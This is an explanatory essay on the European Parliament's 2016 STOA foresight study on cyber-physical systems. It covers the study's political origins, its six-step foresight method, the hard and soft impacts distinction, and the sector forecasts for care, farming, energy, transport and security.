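# The European Parliament's 2016 foresight study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems

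## What was the study, and why did the Parliament want it?

*Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* examines how robots, driverless vehicles and other networked machines might develop up to 2050, and the ethical and legal problems that might follow. The Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) panel, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who commission research on new technology for their colleagues, published the study in June 2016 as document PE 563.501. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had requested it. The committee was then drafting a resolution on civil law rules for robots, which the full Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017.

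The main report is 48 pages long. Annexes contain the longer briefing papers by outside experts on particular fields. For instance, *CPS for community security and safety* (Henshaw and Van Barneveld, 2016) takes up pages 64 to 74. In a separate policy briefing, also from June 2016, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) sorted the results into seven policy areas and listed each area's open issues, the committees concerned and the laws that might need revisiting.

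Parliamentary staff also made a short video and retold parts of the study for a wider public. *Will autonomous machines make us safer?* (Van Woensel and McCormack, 2016), posted on 18 August, covers security, and *How will robotics applications change the transport of people and goods?* (Van Woensel and Kelly, 2016), posted a day later, covers transport. A podcast followed on 19 November. The August posts draw on the expert papers and add no new evidence.

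### STOA and its foresight unit

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to advise policymakers. The STOA official Wennrich explains in *The STOA Programme of the European Parliament* that parliaments began to set up bodies for it because some members saw that they needed to better understand the social, economic and environmental aspects of the scientific and technical choices they had to make.

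The European Parliament adopted a report in favour of such an office in October 1985. It launched STOA as an 18-month pilot in March 1987 and made it permanent in September 1988, on condition that it serve every standing committee. These dates come from the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a directory by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies. MEPs on the panel choose the subjects. Any committee or individual member can propose a project, which the panel may accept, change, merge with another or reject. A secretariat then hires universities, institutes or consultancies to do the research.

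In 2015 the STOA panel grew from 15 MEPs to 24, drawn from eight committees. The Legal Affairs Committee was one of the two new committees, according to STOA's annual report (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2016). It had only just gained seats on the panel that would decide whether to carry out the study it asked for.

STOA's secretariat belongs to the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of the Parliament's in-house research service. In 2014 the unit gained a second branch, the Scientific Foresight Service, to look further ahead than ordinary technology assessment does. Van Woensel and Vrščaj (2015) justified this longer view by arguing that technologies often have unintended effects. Cars pollute and cause accidents, and the internet has changed how people speak and what they value in one another. Some of these effects are hard to calculate or cannot be clearly traced to a cause, so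 nobody can establish who is responsible for them. They wanted MEPs to consider a broad range of possible long-term outcomes while a law was still being planned, and outlined a six-step procedure for doing so.

The study of cyber-physical systems was an early use of that procedure. The service aimed to look 20 to 50 years ahead, and the study's horizon was 2050, 34 years away.

### A working group on robots

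The request came out of a small political campaign by Mady Delvaux, a former minister from Luxembourg and a member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats group. In autumn 2014, the year she entered the Parliament, she attended a workshop on RoboLaw, a research project that the European Commission had funded to produce guidelines for regulating robotics. She later told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that the project's results "laid the cornerstone" of the Parliament's work. She told Robohub that after the workshop she lobbied colleagues on the Legal Affairs Committee to set up a working group.

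The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence on 20 January 2015, according to the explanatory statement in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Mady Delvaux chaired the group, which included members of the industry, internal market and employment committees and heard experts from many disciplines. Its main task was to draft civil law rules on matters such as who pays when a machine causes damage. Delvaux excluded robots used as weapons.

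Delvaux's reasons were mostly practical. When EuropaWire (2015) published an interview with her on 23 April 2015, the Commission was already funding robotics research, but the Union had no legislation on robotics. In the interview, which also appears in EU Reporter's *Mady Delvaux*, she pointed out that the existing machinery directive covered a machine's speed and some technical parameters but not its intelligence. She wanted common standards, clear liability, protection of personal data and defences against hacking. She also feared for European industry, arguing that without its own legal framework the Union would see foreign robots take over its market. A year later, speaking to Weng, she added that the Vienna Convention on road traffic was incompatible with testing autonomous vehicles on public roads.

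Neither interview covers machines that might outgrow human control. Delvaux called androids "our last concern" and told Weng that legal personality for robots could wait until lawmakers had dealt with self-driving cars and drones.

RoboLaw had already given the committee a legal starting point, and STOA could look further ahead. In *How will robots change our lives?*, Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016) wrote that the study was meant to help MEPs anticipate "possible future concerns" about cyber-physical systems, robotics and artificial intelligence, and to supply evidence to Delvaux's group. In the policy briefing, the research service said more bluntly that the Parliament should be able to plan ahead rather than react later to an unforeseen accident or disaster.

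Delvaux was also STOA's lead panel member for the project, as Kuljanic and Cunha (2015) noted in *Science and technology* when it was starting. The same politician therefore wanted the evidence, followed the study for the panel and wrote the draft that was supposed to use it. This meant at least one politician would read the study carefully, but it probably also tied research looking ahead to 2050 rather closely to current legal questions. In her draft, Delvaux asked for law on developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, less than half the period the study covered.

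### How the Parliament asks for a law

In most areas, only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can propose EU laws. The Parliament amends and passes these proposals together with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Parliament to ask the Commission to propose a law.

A committee first drafts a report setting out what the law should contain. Other committees send in opinions, members propose amendments, and the full Parliament votes on the result. The request needs an absolute majority, which is more than half of all MEPs, not just of those voting. In 2017 that meant 376 of 751. The robotics resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. In the resolution, MEPs asked the Commission for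 a directive, a type of law that sets a result member states must achieve but lets them choose how.

Even then, the Commission need not propose anything, though it must state its reasons if it refuses, according to FIAMC's *Robots*, a medical federation's copy of a Parliament press release. A STOA study is therefore far from a binding rule. It can inform a committee, whose report can become a request that the Commission can turn down. EPTA concedes that the influence of such studies is hard to measure, partly because legislation seldom quotes them.

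### Cyber-physical systems, robots and AI

Van Woensel and colleagues define cyber-physical systems (CPS) as systems of "networked computers, robots and artificial intelligence" that interact with their physical surroundings. Engineers use the term more broadly. *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Khargonekar and Sampath, 2020) describes CPS as a combination of controls, communications, computing and physical systems, which need not include robots or AI. Both definitions involve a loop in which sensors collect information about the world, computers work out a response, and machinery carries it out.

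"Robot" has no settled definition. When an interviewer asked Delvaux for one, she said it was very difficult to find and instead listed industrial robots, vacuum cleaners, intelligent fridges, surgical robots, drones, cars and, finally, artificial intelligence. In ordinary use, a robot is a single machine with a body that does physical work with some independence. Artificial intelligence is software that recognises, predicts, plans or decides, whatever it runs on. Three cases show how far the terms overlap.

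A driverless car fits all of them. It monitors the road through cameras and other sensors, its software chooses a course, and it steers and brakes accordingly, often while exchanging data with other systems. It was also the project's stock example. Van Woensel and colleagues ask who could be held responsible if a car has an accident while driving an unaccompanied child to school.

A smart grid is an electricity network in which meters, sensors and software keep supply and demand in balance. It is a cyber-physical system because it acts on the physical world, by opening switches or charging batteries. Few people would call it a robot, since it has no single body and may spread over a whole country. Whether it involves AI depends on the software, because fixed control rules can do much of the balancing. Energy and critical infrastructure was one of the seven fields in the study, so the STOA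 wording "computers, robots and artificial intelligence" must be a list of typical components, not requirements, although a strict reading might exclude a grid with no robots.

A chatbot, a program that converses in writing, is AI but not, on its own, a cyber-physical system. A November 2016 note on security says that cyber-physical systems sense their environment and that their actions have a physical impact (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2016), whereas a chatbot on its own only takes in and produces text. It would also not meet the Parliament's later description of a smart robot, which includes "at least a minor physical support". If someone connects the same program to door locks or a delivery drone, it becomes part of a cyber-physical system without any change to its code.

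The definition therefore depends on what a machine is attached to, not on how capable it is. It covers a washing machine that picks its own cycle, an example the research service gives. It covers general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and is not built for one sector or machine, only when somebody gives that AI equipment to run. The study did not follow this definition everywhere, since its description of its purpose named artificial intelligence separately. But the fields it examined, from farming and manufacturing to healthcare and transport, all involve machines that handle things or people.

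### Who did the work, and when

Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, coordinated the project. Seven engineers and technologists advised on the opening phase, a horizon scan, or structured search for trends and early signs of change. For example, Michael Henshaw of Loughborough University wrote on security with Joost van Barneveld of Technopolis, and the consultant Haydn Thompson wrote on transport. Three scholars from Maastricht University worked on the scenarios, invented accounts of possible futures meant to provoke questions rather than predict. Parliamentary staff handled the last phase themselves, working back from those futures to present law. Lieve Van Woensel, Christian Kurrer and Mihalis Kritikos edited the full study.

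Two workshops took place in the middle of this work. Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament* (2016) records a "360 degrees envisioning workshop" in Brussels on 14 January 2016. The scenario workshop followed five weeks later, according to Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament. Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems* (2016).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2015 | The Legal Affairs Committee sets up its working group on robotics |
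| October 2015 | The STOA study gets under way |
| 14 January 2016 | Envisioning workshop in Brussels |
| 18 February 2016 | Scenario workshop |
| 31 May 2016 | Date of Delvaux's draft robotics report |
| June 2016 | STOA publishes the study and the policy briefing |
| 27 January 2017 | Date of the committee's final report |
| 16 February 2017 | The Parliament adopts the robotics resolution |

Technopolis Group's *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) was finished too late to shape Delvaux's first draft. The study was published on 1 June, slightly after the date on her draft, and the Parliament's staff announced it on 30 June. Delvaux was on the panel, however, so she could have drawn on the workshops and interim results. Van Woensel and colleagues recommended the finished study mainly as a tool for the other committees, which still had to write their opinions. The committee's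 final report does not include the study among the documents cited at its head, but the adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), does, so members must have added the reference in the three weeks before adoption.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A crash or malfunction does not count if the user, the manufacturer, a public authority or anyone else can still step in.

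Delvaux and her colleagues wanted to settle who pays when a robot does damage. The people they consulted spent a winter imagining autonomous machines in 2050. How close did their scenarios come to highly autonomous AI, loss of control and long-term risk, and which of these concerns could their method have revealed?

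## How was the study meant to turn guesses about 2050 into advice?

The Scientific Foresight Unit had a written procedure before its first study. STOA's *Towards Scientific Foresight in the European Parliament* (2015), a 30-page concept paper, sets out six steps for getting from a new technology to something an MEP can use. Its authors, Van Woensel and Vrščaj, presented the approach to the STOA panel in Strasbourg on 15 January 2015 to get members' views.

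The six steps are topic selection, horizon scanning, "360-degree envisioning", scenario development, legislative backcasting and sense-making. The staff developed these steps in 2014 and 2015 with parliamentarians and foresight experts, according to Boucher's 2016 conference abstract, *Socio-Technical Futures for Parliamentary Research*. Boucher still called the method experimental. Its two pilot projects were on cyber-physical systems and assistive technologies.

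Van Woensel and colleagues group these steps into the study's three phases and put the envisioning and the scenarios together in the second. They leave out topic selection, which came before the study, and treat sense-making as part of the legal work.

### Choosing a topic and scanning the field

The unit looks for topics that might disrupt society, as Van Woensel and Joseph wrote in *Foresight* (2017). To help the panel choose, the foresight staff planned regular reports on trends in science and technology. The first, published in January 2015, covered ten technologies, including autonomous vehicles, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Parliament's science panel will promote 'evidence-based policy-making'*. In this case a committee had already asked for help with robots, so the first step probably needed little searching. The study began with a very broad subject, a horizon of 2050 and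 a committee that had its own report to write.

For the horizon scan, the technical specialists drew on their knowledge of current research and products to write the briefing papers on the seven fields. Each paper described the main trends in its field and gave a first account of their possible effects on society.

A scan can also start from data. STOA (2017) published one in which data analytics experts looked for "trendy" topics, analysed the controversies between the groups involved and then examined eight topics in depth. The 2016 scan relied instead on the judgement of a few people, each with a field to cover. A development outside those fields could enter the scan only if one of these people thought to mention it.

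### Envisioning and the STEEPED checklist

The third step, 360-degree envisioning, is a facilitated brainstorming session. Technical experts explain what machines can do now and may do later, and discuss with social scientists how this might affect people. Representatives of groups with a stake in the technology also take part. The session begins with the results of the scan and, according to Van Woensel and Joseph, usually ends with "long lists of hopes and fears", including unintended effects.

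The group works through a checklist called STEEPED so that the discussion covers more than one kind of effect. The letters stand for social, technological, economic, environmental, political, ethical and demographic. Foresight practitioners use several such lists, and the European Commission's *Foresight Menu* includes a shorter one, STEEPL, in which the L stands for legal. STEEPED has no separate letter for law, which Van Woensel and colleagues group with politics.

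Suppose the group is considering a robot for the home of an 82-year-old woman who lives alone. It lifts her out of bed, fetches things and reminds her to take her medicine. The group's notes might look like this:

| Heading | Possible effects and questions |
|---|---|
| Social | Her children visit less because they know she has help, or enjoy their visits more because they no longer spend them on chores. |
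| Technological | The robot needs a working internet connection. One faulty update could disable every robot of the same model overnight. |
| Economic | The care agency needs fewer night staff. Families who cannot afford a robot may wait longer for a human carer. |
| Environmental | Carers drive less, but somebody has to make, charge and dispose of the batteries. |
| Political and legal | Should public insurance pay for the robot? Who pays if it drops her? |
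| Ethical | If she refuses her medicine, may the robot tell her doctor? Should it act as if it were fond of her? |
| Demographic | Demand rises as the population ages. More old people may stay in villages that the young have left. |

Such a list will make it harder for engineers to talk only about engineering. But Van Woensel and Joseph claim too much when they write that the checklist can "ensure that all possible outcomes are explored". A heading reminds people to consider a topic, but the outcomes they think of depend on what they know. None of the seven headings directly covers whether anyone could still stop the machine, so somebody would have to raise this under technology, politics or ethics.

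### Hard and soft impacts

Some of the effects in the table are fairly easy to assess. Engineers can count how often the robot drops people, and insurers can estimate the cost of the injuries. If it drops someone once in every 100,000 lifts and a fall costs €20,000 on average, the expected cost is 20 cents per lift, which a regulator can compare with the record of human carers. Nobody can make the same calculation for the effect of children visiting less.

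Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the Normative Challenges Posed by Technology's 'Soft' Impacts*, calls the first kind of effect a hard impact and the second a soft one. Swierstra is a philosopher at Maastricht University, where the study's scenario team also worked. Swierstra traces the distinction to the history of technology assessment. Assessors wanted engineers and policymakers to take their warnings seriously, so they concentrated on effects that they could quantify, that everyone agreed were harmful, and that the technology directly caused. Poisoning, explosions and pollution all qualify. Authorities can hold a company responsible for such effects, which gives it a strong reason to prevent them. Swierstra thinks this has worked well and made technology safer.

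Soft impacts fail these tests. Swierstra's main example is the worry that the internet makes people shallow and cheapens friendship. Shallowness is difficult to measure, and people disagree about whether the new habits are worse than the old ones or merely different. Even if everyone agreed that something had been lost, they could not blame the internet alone, because its users helped bring about the change. Soft impacts are therefore qualitative, morally ambiguous and without a single clear cause. Lindeman (2018), in *Experiencing socio-technical futures*, attributes much the same three features to an earlier text (2012) by Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder. Swierstra calls such effects "orphan impacts" because it is unclear who, if anyone, should answer for them.

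Moral ambiguity matters most for a study that looks 34 years ahead, because a technology can change the standards by which people judge it. The contraceptive pill looked deeply suspect by the dominant morals of the 1950s because it let women ignore the rules on chastity without risking pregnancy. Pessimists correctly foresaw that women would break away from those rules. They saw this as decay, but many people now see it as emancipation. Attitudes to care robots might change in the same way. The idea of a machine comforting a dying man may repel people today, but their grandchildren may think it cruel to leave him without one. Swierstra warns equally against assuming that present morals are right and that future ones will be better.

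An effect can be hard in one respect and soft in another. Biologists may be able to calculate how likely a genetically modified plant is to spread, while people still disagree about whether this would be a problem. The line between hard and soft also moves over time. Environmental damage once attracted little notice but is now a standard concern, whereas engineers today seldom worry about the complaint that a food is "unnatural". Swierstra adds that the distinction is partly rhetorical, since policymakers and companies use it to mark off the effects they are willing to accept responsibility for.

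The editors of the STOA study used the term differently. In a footnote they gave effects on health, the environment and safety as examples of soft impacts, and Van Woensel and Joseph repeated this in 2017. But Swierstra gives those same three values as the clear, uncontroversial basis of *hard* impacts. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the unit's earlier writing. In January 2015 Van Woensel and Vrščaj contrasted soft impacts with health risks, on the grounds that people can calculate health risks.

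The footnote makes some sense. If the old woman slowly loses her strength because the robot does all the lifting, doctors may find the effect hard to measure and even harder to blame on anyone, but everyone would agree that it was bad for her. The editors kept two of Swierstra's criteria, difficulty of measurement and unclear responsibility, and dropped moral disagreement. Van Woensel and Vrščaj's own example, the child alone in a driverless car, also involves no moral disagreement. Everyone agrees that a crash would be terrible, and the only open question is who is liable.

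This turns an argument about how people should live into one about who pays, which is closer to a legal affairs committee's work. However, the looser definition can include dangers that are plainly bad but that nobody can calculate, such as loss of control over an AI system.

### Telling stories about the future

In the fourth step, scenario writers turn the lists of hopes and fears into invented futures. Van Woensel and Joseph say the unit uses professional scenario developers. For this study, the three Maastricht scholars did much of the work, which produced four scenarios.

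Swierstra's paper explains why stories can be useful to a parliament. Assessors anticipate a hard impact by multiplying its probability by the amount of harm. A soft impact is usually a gradual change in a practice, such as nursing or bringing up children, so there is no single event whose probability they could estimate. A story can show several people reacting differently to a new machine and let readers judge the result as if they were living with it.

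Stories can also reveal values that people do not know they hold. When Swierstra asks students to write down the norms they follow in class, they list only a few, such as arriving on time and switching off their phones, and these are the ones that people often break. The rest go unnoticed until something disturbs them, which a new technology can do even if it is imaginary. Few people could say exactly what they expect of a nurse, but many would quickly notice what was missing if a robot took over the job.

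A scenario about the care robot might follow the woman through one morning in 2045. She refuses her pills. The robot tells her daughter, who turns on its camera from her office. The woman throws a towel over the camera, and the robot removes the towel because its instructions are to keep her in view. Nobody is injured and the robot works as its makers intended, so an ordinary safety test would find nothing wrong. Readers will probably still feel that something is wrong, and can start to discuss whether the daughter should have this access and whether the woman should be able to switch the robot off.

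Such scenarios are exploratory, not predictive. Swierstra argues that nobody can predict soft impacts, because they depend on how people choose to respond. The stories must still be plausible, and critics can test them against what engineers could build, what society wants and what is known of human psychology. The *Foresight Dictionary* similarly distinguishes foresight from forecasting. A forecaster estimates how quantities will change in a world that otherwise stays much the same, while foresight allows for new kinds of things. Van Woensel and Joseph say the benefit is that people feel more comfortable with uncertainty once they know what types of consequences to prepare for.

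The study gives no probabilities for its four futures. This was sensible, because any figure for 2050 would have been close to invention, but it leaves a committee with no way to rank its worries. A likely nuisance and an unlikely catastrophe can appear on the same list, and the better-told story may get more attention. Lindeman objects that people who imagine scenarios cannot get beyond their own experience.

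### Working back to present law

Backcasting usually begins with a future that somebody wants. The EEAC Network, which links European advisory councils on the environment, describes it as working back from that future to find the steps that would lead there from the present. For example, a city that wants no road deaths in 2050 might conclude that it needs protected cycle lanes on every main road by 2040, must start building them by 2030, and should change its planning rules now. In a presentation on foresight in parliaments, Erokhin contrasts this with scenario-building, which follows present trends into several possible futures. Erokhin recommends using scenarios to widen the imagination and backcasting to turn a vision into concrete steps.

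In the fifth step of the STOA method, which the study calls legal backcasting, the Parliament's staff identified the areas of law touched by the concerns from the earlier steps. They did not work from a preferred future. They listed the legal concerns and the existing laws that might need review. In the care robot story, the daughter's use of the camera would involve data protection law. The robot's removal of the towel might fall under rules on patients' consent, or under no existing rule, which would also be useful to know.

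The STOA exercise was closer to a test of the law than to a plan. The European Parliament's *Evidence for policy-making* describes checking the body of legislation against scenarios as a form of "stress testing". The EEAC Network lists a separate technique, wind-tunnelling, for testing policies against different possible futures. Wind-tunnelling would be a better name for the STOA exercise, except that the term normally refers to testing proposed policies, and the staff were examining laws already in force.

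In their concept paper, Van Woensel and Vrščaj had hoped for something more like ordinary backcasting. They wrote that foresight studies would assess "legislative pathways" to a range of possible futures and help MEPs align their decisions with desirable ones. But officials who serve members of every party could hardly choose the desirable future for them. This is probably why the legal version starts from concerns, which members can share even when they want different things.

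In the policy briefing, the European Parliamentary Research Service identified issues that lawmakers would probably have to deal with, but did not judge in advance which instrument would suit each one. It might be a new EU law, a change to an existing one, national legislation, an international convention, or a softer measure such as a code of conduct or a technical standard from a body like the International Organization for Standardization. A separate final chapter discusses ethical aspects, including worries that did not lead to any particular law.

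### Making sense of it for members

In the last step, sense-making, the results reach the politicians. Its full name in Boucher's abstract is "sense-making for empowering MEPs". Parliamentary staff turn the scenarios and the legal list into documents that busy members might read. For this study they suggested the policy briefing to eight committees, including those for agriculture, employment, transport and civil liberties. A member of the transport committee could thus go straight to the material on driverless vehicles.

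Nobody decides which future to aim for until this point. The staff pass on challenges and opportunities, along with legal and ethical reflections, and members may then identify ways to work towards the futures they want and avoid the others (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017). Ordinary backcasting begins with this choice, whereas the STOA method leaves it to elected politicians at the end. This is more democratic, but the process can stop at a list of interesting questions if no member takes them up.

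Members also have reasons not to. A parliament's mandate is much shorter than the trends it has to deal with, which Erokhin calls a "legislative time-horizon problem". An MEP reading the study in 2016 faced seven European elections before 2050. MEPs therefore had a clear reason to favour a worry that a committee could attach to a law already under discussion over one that might become urgent in the 2040s.

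Van Woensel and Vrščaj had promised to assess the impact of the first pilots thoroughly before deciding how to use the method in future, and to submit an article on it to a peer-reviewed journal. In September 2017, Van Woensel and Joseph wrote that the first pilot, the robotics study, had helped the Legal Affairs Committee and its working group prepare their resolution. This was not an independent assessment, because Van Woensel had edited the study and helped design the method.

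## What did the scan of seven fields expect?

The rest of the study drew on the seven briefing papers. Thompson covered transport and Henshaw covered security. Adriana Tapus of ENSTA ParisTech and Bram Vanderborght of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel covered disability and healthcare with Chiel Scholten of Technopolis. Eldert van Henten of Wageningen University wrote on farming, and Stamatis Karnouskos of the software company SAP wrote on energy. The seventh field was manufacturing.

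In August 2016, parliamentary staff condensed most of these papers into blog posts, which are the source of the outline below. The manufacturing row is instead based on the study's general conclusions on safety and on Roland Berger's *The Digital Transformation of Industry* (2015), a consultancy report that was probably the source of the study's main figure for manufacturing.

| Field | In use or close to it in 2016 | Expected later | Main question |
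|---|---|---|---|
| Disability and old age | Homes with sensors and alarms | Artificial limbs that respond to brain signals | Which kinds of care should people still give? |
| Healthcare | Automatic insulin pumps, surgical robots | Machines that suggest or choose treatment | May a machine overrule a patient? |
| Farming and food | Milking machines, drones that inspect crops | Lighter machines that replace low-skilled labour | What happens to farm workers, and to the animals? |
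| Manufacturing | Connected production lines | Factories that adapt to single customers at short notice | How can people work safely beside robots? |
| Energy and infrastructure | Smart meters | Large-scale storage, "virtual power plants" | Who may see what a meter reveals? |
| Transport and logistics | Blind-spot warnings | Cars and lorries without drivers | Who is liable for a crash? |
| Security and safety | Border drones, networked medical devices | Rescue machines that make their own decisions | Who else could take control of the machine? |

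### Care, medicine and farming

The study based its case for machines in care on demography, forecasting that the population over 85 would triple by 2050. This is one of its safer figures. Everyone who will be over 85 in 2050 was already at least 50 when the study came out, so changes in birth rates cannot affect the forecast, though changes in death rates and migration could.

Van Woensel and McCormack (2016), in *Robotic applications will bring about major changes in healthcare*, expected sensors in the home to let medical staff monitor a resident's condition in real time, so that elderly and disabled people could live at home for longer. They also expected robots to operate more precisely than surgeons, with smaller wounds, fewer errors and quicker recovery.

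Machines that make decisions raised harder problems. One question in the post is whether a machine should let a patient do something that will damage her health, inform her doctor or override her. A competent adult may normally refuse treatment, however unwisely, so a machine that overrode her would have more power than her doctor. Another question in the post is whether the producer, the programmer, the medical professional or the patient should answer for any harm. The two questions are connected, because the more a manufacturer had to pay for bad outcomes, the more it would want its machines to overrule patients rather than obey them.

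Pharmaceutical companies and health insurers would both like the data such devices collect. Van Woensel and McCormack wonder whether medical secrecy can survive this demand, and whether researchers should at least get anonymised records to improve treatment.

Of the seven fields, farming had the most positive forecast. Heavy tractors compact the soil, and lighter machines would do less damage. Drones could examine individual plants so that farmers sprayed insecticide only where needed. Van Woensel and McCormack (2016), in *Will robots change the face of agriculture and food production?*, add that better sensors would detect disease in food and that less human handling would reduce contamination. They are less sure what would happen to the relationship between farmers and their animals, which milking machines had already begun to change. They also ask whether it would be ethical for food packaging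 to comment on what people eat.

On jobs, the post says that robots will replace low-skilled and semi-skilled workers but that an equal number of new roles will appear, such as agricultural robot engineer. It gives no evidence that the numbers will match, and a fruit picker who loses their job is unlikely to become an engineer. It also reports that the share of Dutch workers employed in agriculture fell from 30% to 2.6% "since 1990". The date is almost certainly a slip for 1900, since farming had long ceased to employ so many Dutch workers by 1990. The fall therefore took about a century, during which tractors, fertiliser and rising wages elsewhere reduced the farm workforce and most people who left farming found other work. This tells MEPs little about how fast robots might remove the remaining jobs.

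### Factories and the power grid

The study's largest figure is a possible €1.25 trillion of added value from manufacturing in 2025. Roland Berger, working for the Federation of German Industries, had published the same figure a year earlier, but as the total gain over the ten years to 2025, an average of €125 billion a year. European manufacturing produces somewhat over €2 trillion of value a year, so an extra €1.25 trillion in 2025 alone would have been an increase of about half.

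Roland Berger's figure depended on European firms succeeding in the digital transformation. If they missed it, the consultants estimated, they would lose €605 billion over the same period. This estimate assumed that foreign competitors would capture the growing share of industrial value that comes from information technology. The consultants surveyed more than 300 decision-makers at German companies and interviewed 30 senior executives. They then called on governments to support common standards and faster networks, both of which stood to benefit their client's members. They defined Europe as 17 countries, including Norway and Turkey but excluding most of the Union's eastern members.

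The target year has passed, but nobody can observe how much value European industry would have added without digital technology. Manufacturing's share of the economy is a rough check. When Roland Berger was writing, the Commission wanted to raise that share from 16% to 20% by 2020, but manufacturing still accounts for about 16% of the Union's value added, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*. Digital technology may have prevented a decline, but it has not produced the industrial revival the Commission hoped for.

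In factories, the main concern was physical safety. Van Woensel and colleagues concluded that safety regulations would need updating for machines that operate close to people. Van Woensel and McCormack (2016) report in *What if I had to put my safety in the hands of a robot?* that most fatal accidents in factories with such machines happen during maintenance, when a robot moves in a way the worker did not expect. The robot may be following its program correctly when this happens.

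An electricity grid has to match supply and demand continuously, which is difficult when much of the supply depends on wind and sun. Karnouskos and Joost van Barneveld expected smart meters to report consumption in real time and storage to cover the gaps. Operators could also run many small generators and batteries together as one power station, called a virtual power plant. Households would see how much electricity they were using and could cut back when power was scarce.

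The same readings can expose what people do at home. Van Woensel and Kelly (2016), in *How will robotic applications in the energy grid change our lives?*, note that an analyst can identify the film someone is watching from the power their television draws. On some sets, bright scenes use more electricity than dark ones, so each film produces its own pattern of power use. Less frequent readings would hide the film, though they might still show when a house was empty. Van Woensel and Kelly ask how much detail to keep so that researchers can use the data without invading anyone's privacy, and whether companies may sell it.

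Van Woensel and Kelly's post about "critical infrastructure" mentions television habits but does not discuss sabotage of the grid, which might seem the more serious concern. Hackers had cut off electricity in parts of western Ukraine in December 2015.

### Transport

Thompson and Christien Enzing of Technopolis began with devices that only advise a driver, such as sensors that detect a cyclist in a lorry's blind spot. They expected automation to progress to driverless vehicles, along with automated lorries and warehouses. Better scheduling would reduce emissions by letting lorries carry fuller loads and avoid congestion. But cheaper transport could also put more vehicles on the road, and the net effect would depend on how many.

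The safety argument for driverless cars was that human error causes most crashes, so replacing human decisions should prevent many of them and make insurance cheaper. Van Woensel and McCormack add that driverless cars do not get tired or suffer from road rage. The argument was reasonable but unproven. Accident statistics count the crashes that drivers cause but not the far more numerous ones they avoid. A machine may also make mistakes that no person would.

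In 2016, for example, a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode failed to recognise another vehicle against a bright sky, and its driver was killed. The Parliament's staff drew two lessons from the crash. Van Woensel and Kelly pointed to the danger that people would trust the technology too much, whereas Van Woensel and McCormack wrote that the cars needed more work. Both were probably right, but the remedies differ, because better sensors will not help a driver who has stopped watching the road and may even make drivers less attentive.

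Liability was the main legal issue. In 2016, some manufacturers were already accepting responsibility for crashes, and Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom had reviewed their laws to allow tests on public roads.

The transport post also describes what a car could reveal about its owner: when she is at home, where she spends her evenings, how she gets to work and who her friends are. Knowing when she is at home would help a burglar. Hackers might also attack the vehicle itself, which the post calls a risk of "cyber-terrorism".

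### Security and safety

Henshaw and Van Barneveld had the broadest subject, because almost any machine can protect people or endanger them. Robots can search a collapsed building for survivors without risking a rescuer's life. Drones can patrol borders or help relief agencies see where refugees are heading, but they can also carry guns or explosives. The Parliament's staff cite a case in which someone flew a drone carrying radioactive sand onto the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. Police in Tokyo responded with drones that catch other drones in nets.

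The most disturbing example was an insulin pump with a wireless connection, which lets a doctor or patient adjust the dose without touching the device. Van Woensel and McCormack warn that a hacker who gains control of the pump could deliver a fatal dose. Their later note explains why such devices are vulnerable. Companies increasingly connect the information systems that store and process their data to the operational systems that run equipment. The operational systems are usually less secure, partly because their designers seldom expected outsiders to reach them. An intruder can enter through these systems and use the connection to steal data or corrupt the machine.

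Both posts suggest quantum cryptography as a defence. In its best-known form, two parties create a secret key by exchanging single particles of light. Anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, so the parties can detect the eavesdropper and discard the key. The August post expects "nearly unbreakable codes", and the November post says that hackers will be unable to defeat the method, at least in theory.

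This was too hopeful. Quantum cryptography protects a message in transit. It does not help if the pump accepts commands from anyone, if its software has a flaw or if the attacker has stolen a nurse's password. Most of the dangers in the security paper came from weak points at the ends of the connection. Quantum cryptography also needs special optical equipment, which would be hard to fit into a device worn on a belt.

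Machines would also record people's identities, purchases, habits and journeys, and governments or companies might link these records. Van Woensel and McCormack feared that people who knew about this surveillance would change their behaviour, even if nobody ever used the information against them. They also asked who should decide the moral rules for machines that have none of their own.

In August they concluded that good and bad effects might balance out overall, leaving the world "neither necessarily safer nor more dangerous". They gave no figures, and it is not clear that the effects can be added up. Safer cars prevent deaths one at a time in many separate places, while a flaw in software shared by thousands of cars could cause accidents in all of them on the same afternoon. Two worlds with the same average number of deaths could therefore have very different chances of a disaster. By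 November the staff had made the prediction conditional, saying that the world should not become less safe provided that lawmakers passed adequate legislation.

### Four recurring concerns

Liability, privacy, data ownership and employment came up in almost every field, partly because of how cyber-physical systems are defined. A machine that senses its surroundings collects data, which raises questions about who owns the data and who may see it. If the machine acts on the physical world, it can injure people, and someone may be liable for the harm. If it can also act without human direction, it can take over paid work.

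The repetition was useful to the Legal Affairs Committee because, if the same gap in liability law affects milking machines, surgical robots and lorries, one general rule might be better than three. It also had a drawback, because the fields differ most in their soft impacts, such as a patient's trust in her doctor or a farmer's attitude to his cows. Henshaw and Van Barneveld acknowledge in their abstract that these impacts are harder to put into law.

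### Three expectations in 2026

The study's expectations can be checked only in part, because only ten of the 34 years it covers have passed and most of the expectations had no date or number. A technology that is missing in 2026 may still arrive by 2050, and one that works now may have effects that nobody has noticed.

Driverless cars have done well by the study's main test, and the 2016 argument about tired and angry drivers now has a large body of evidence behind it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, compared its cars with human drivers in similar conditions over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

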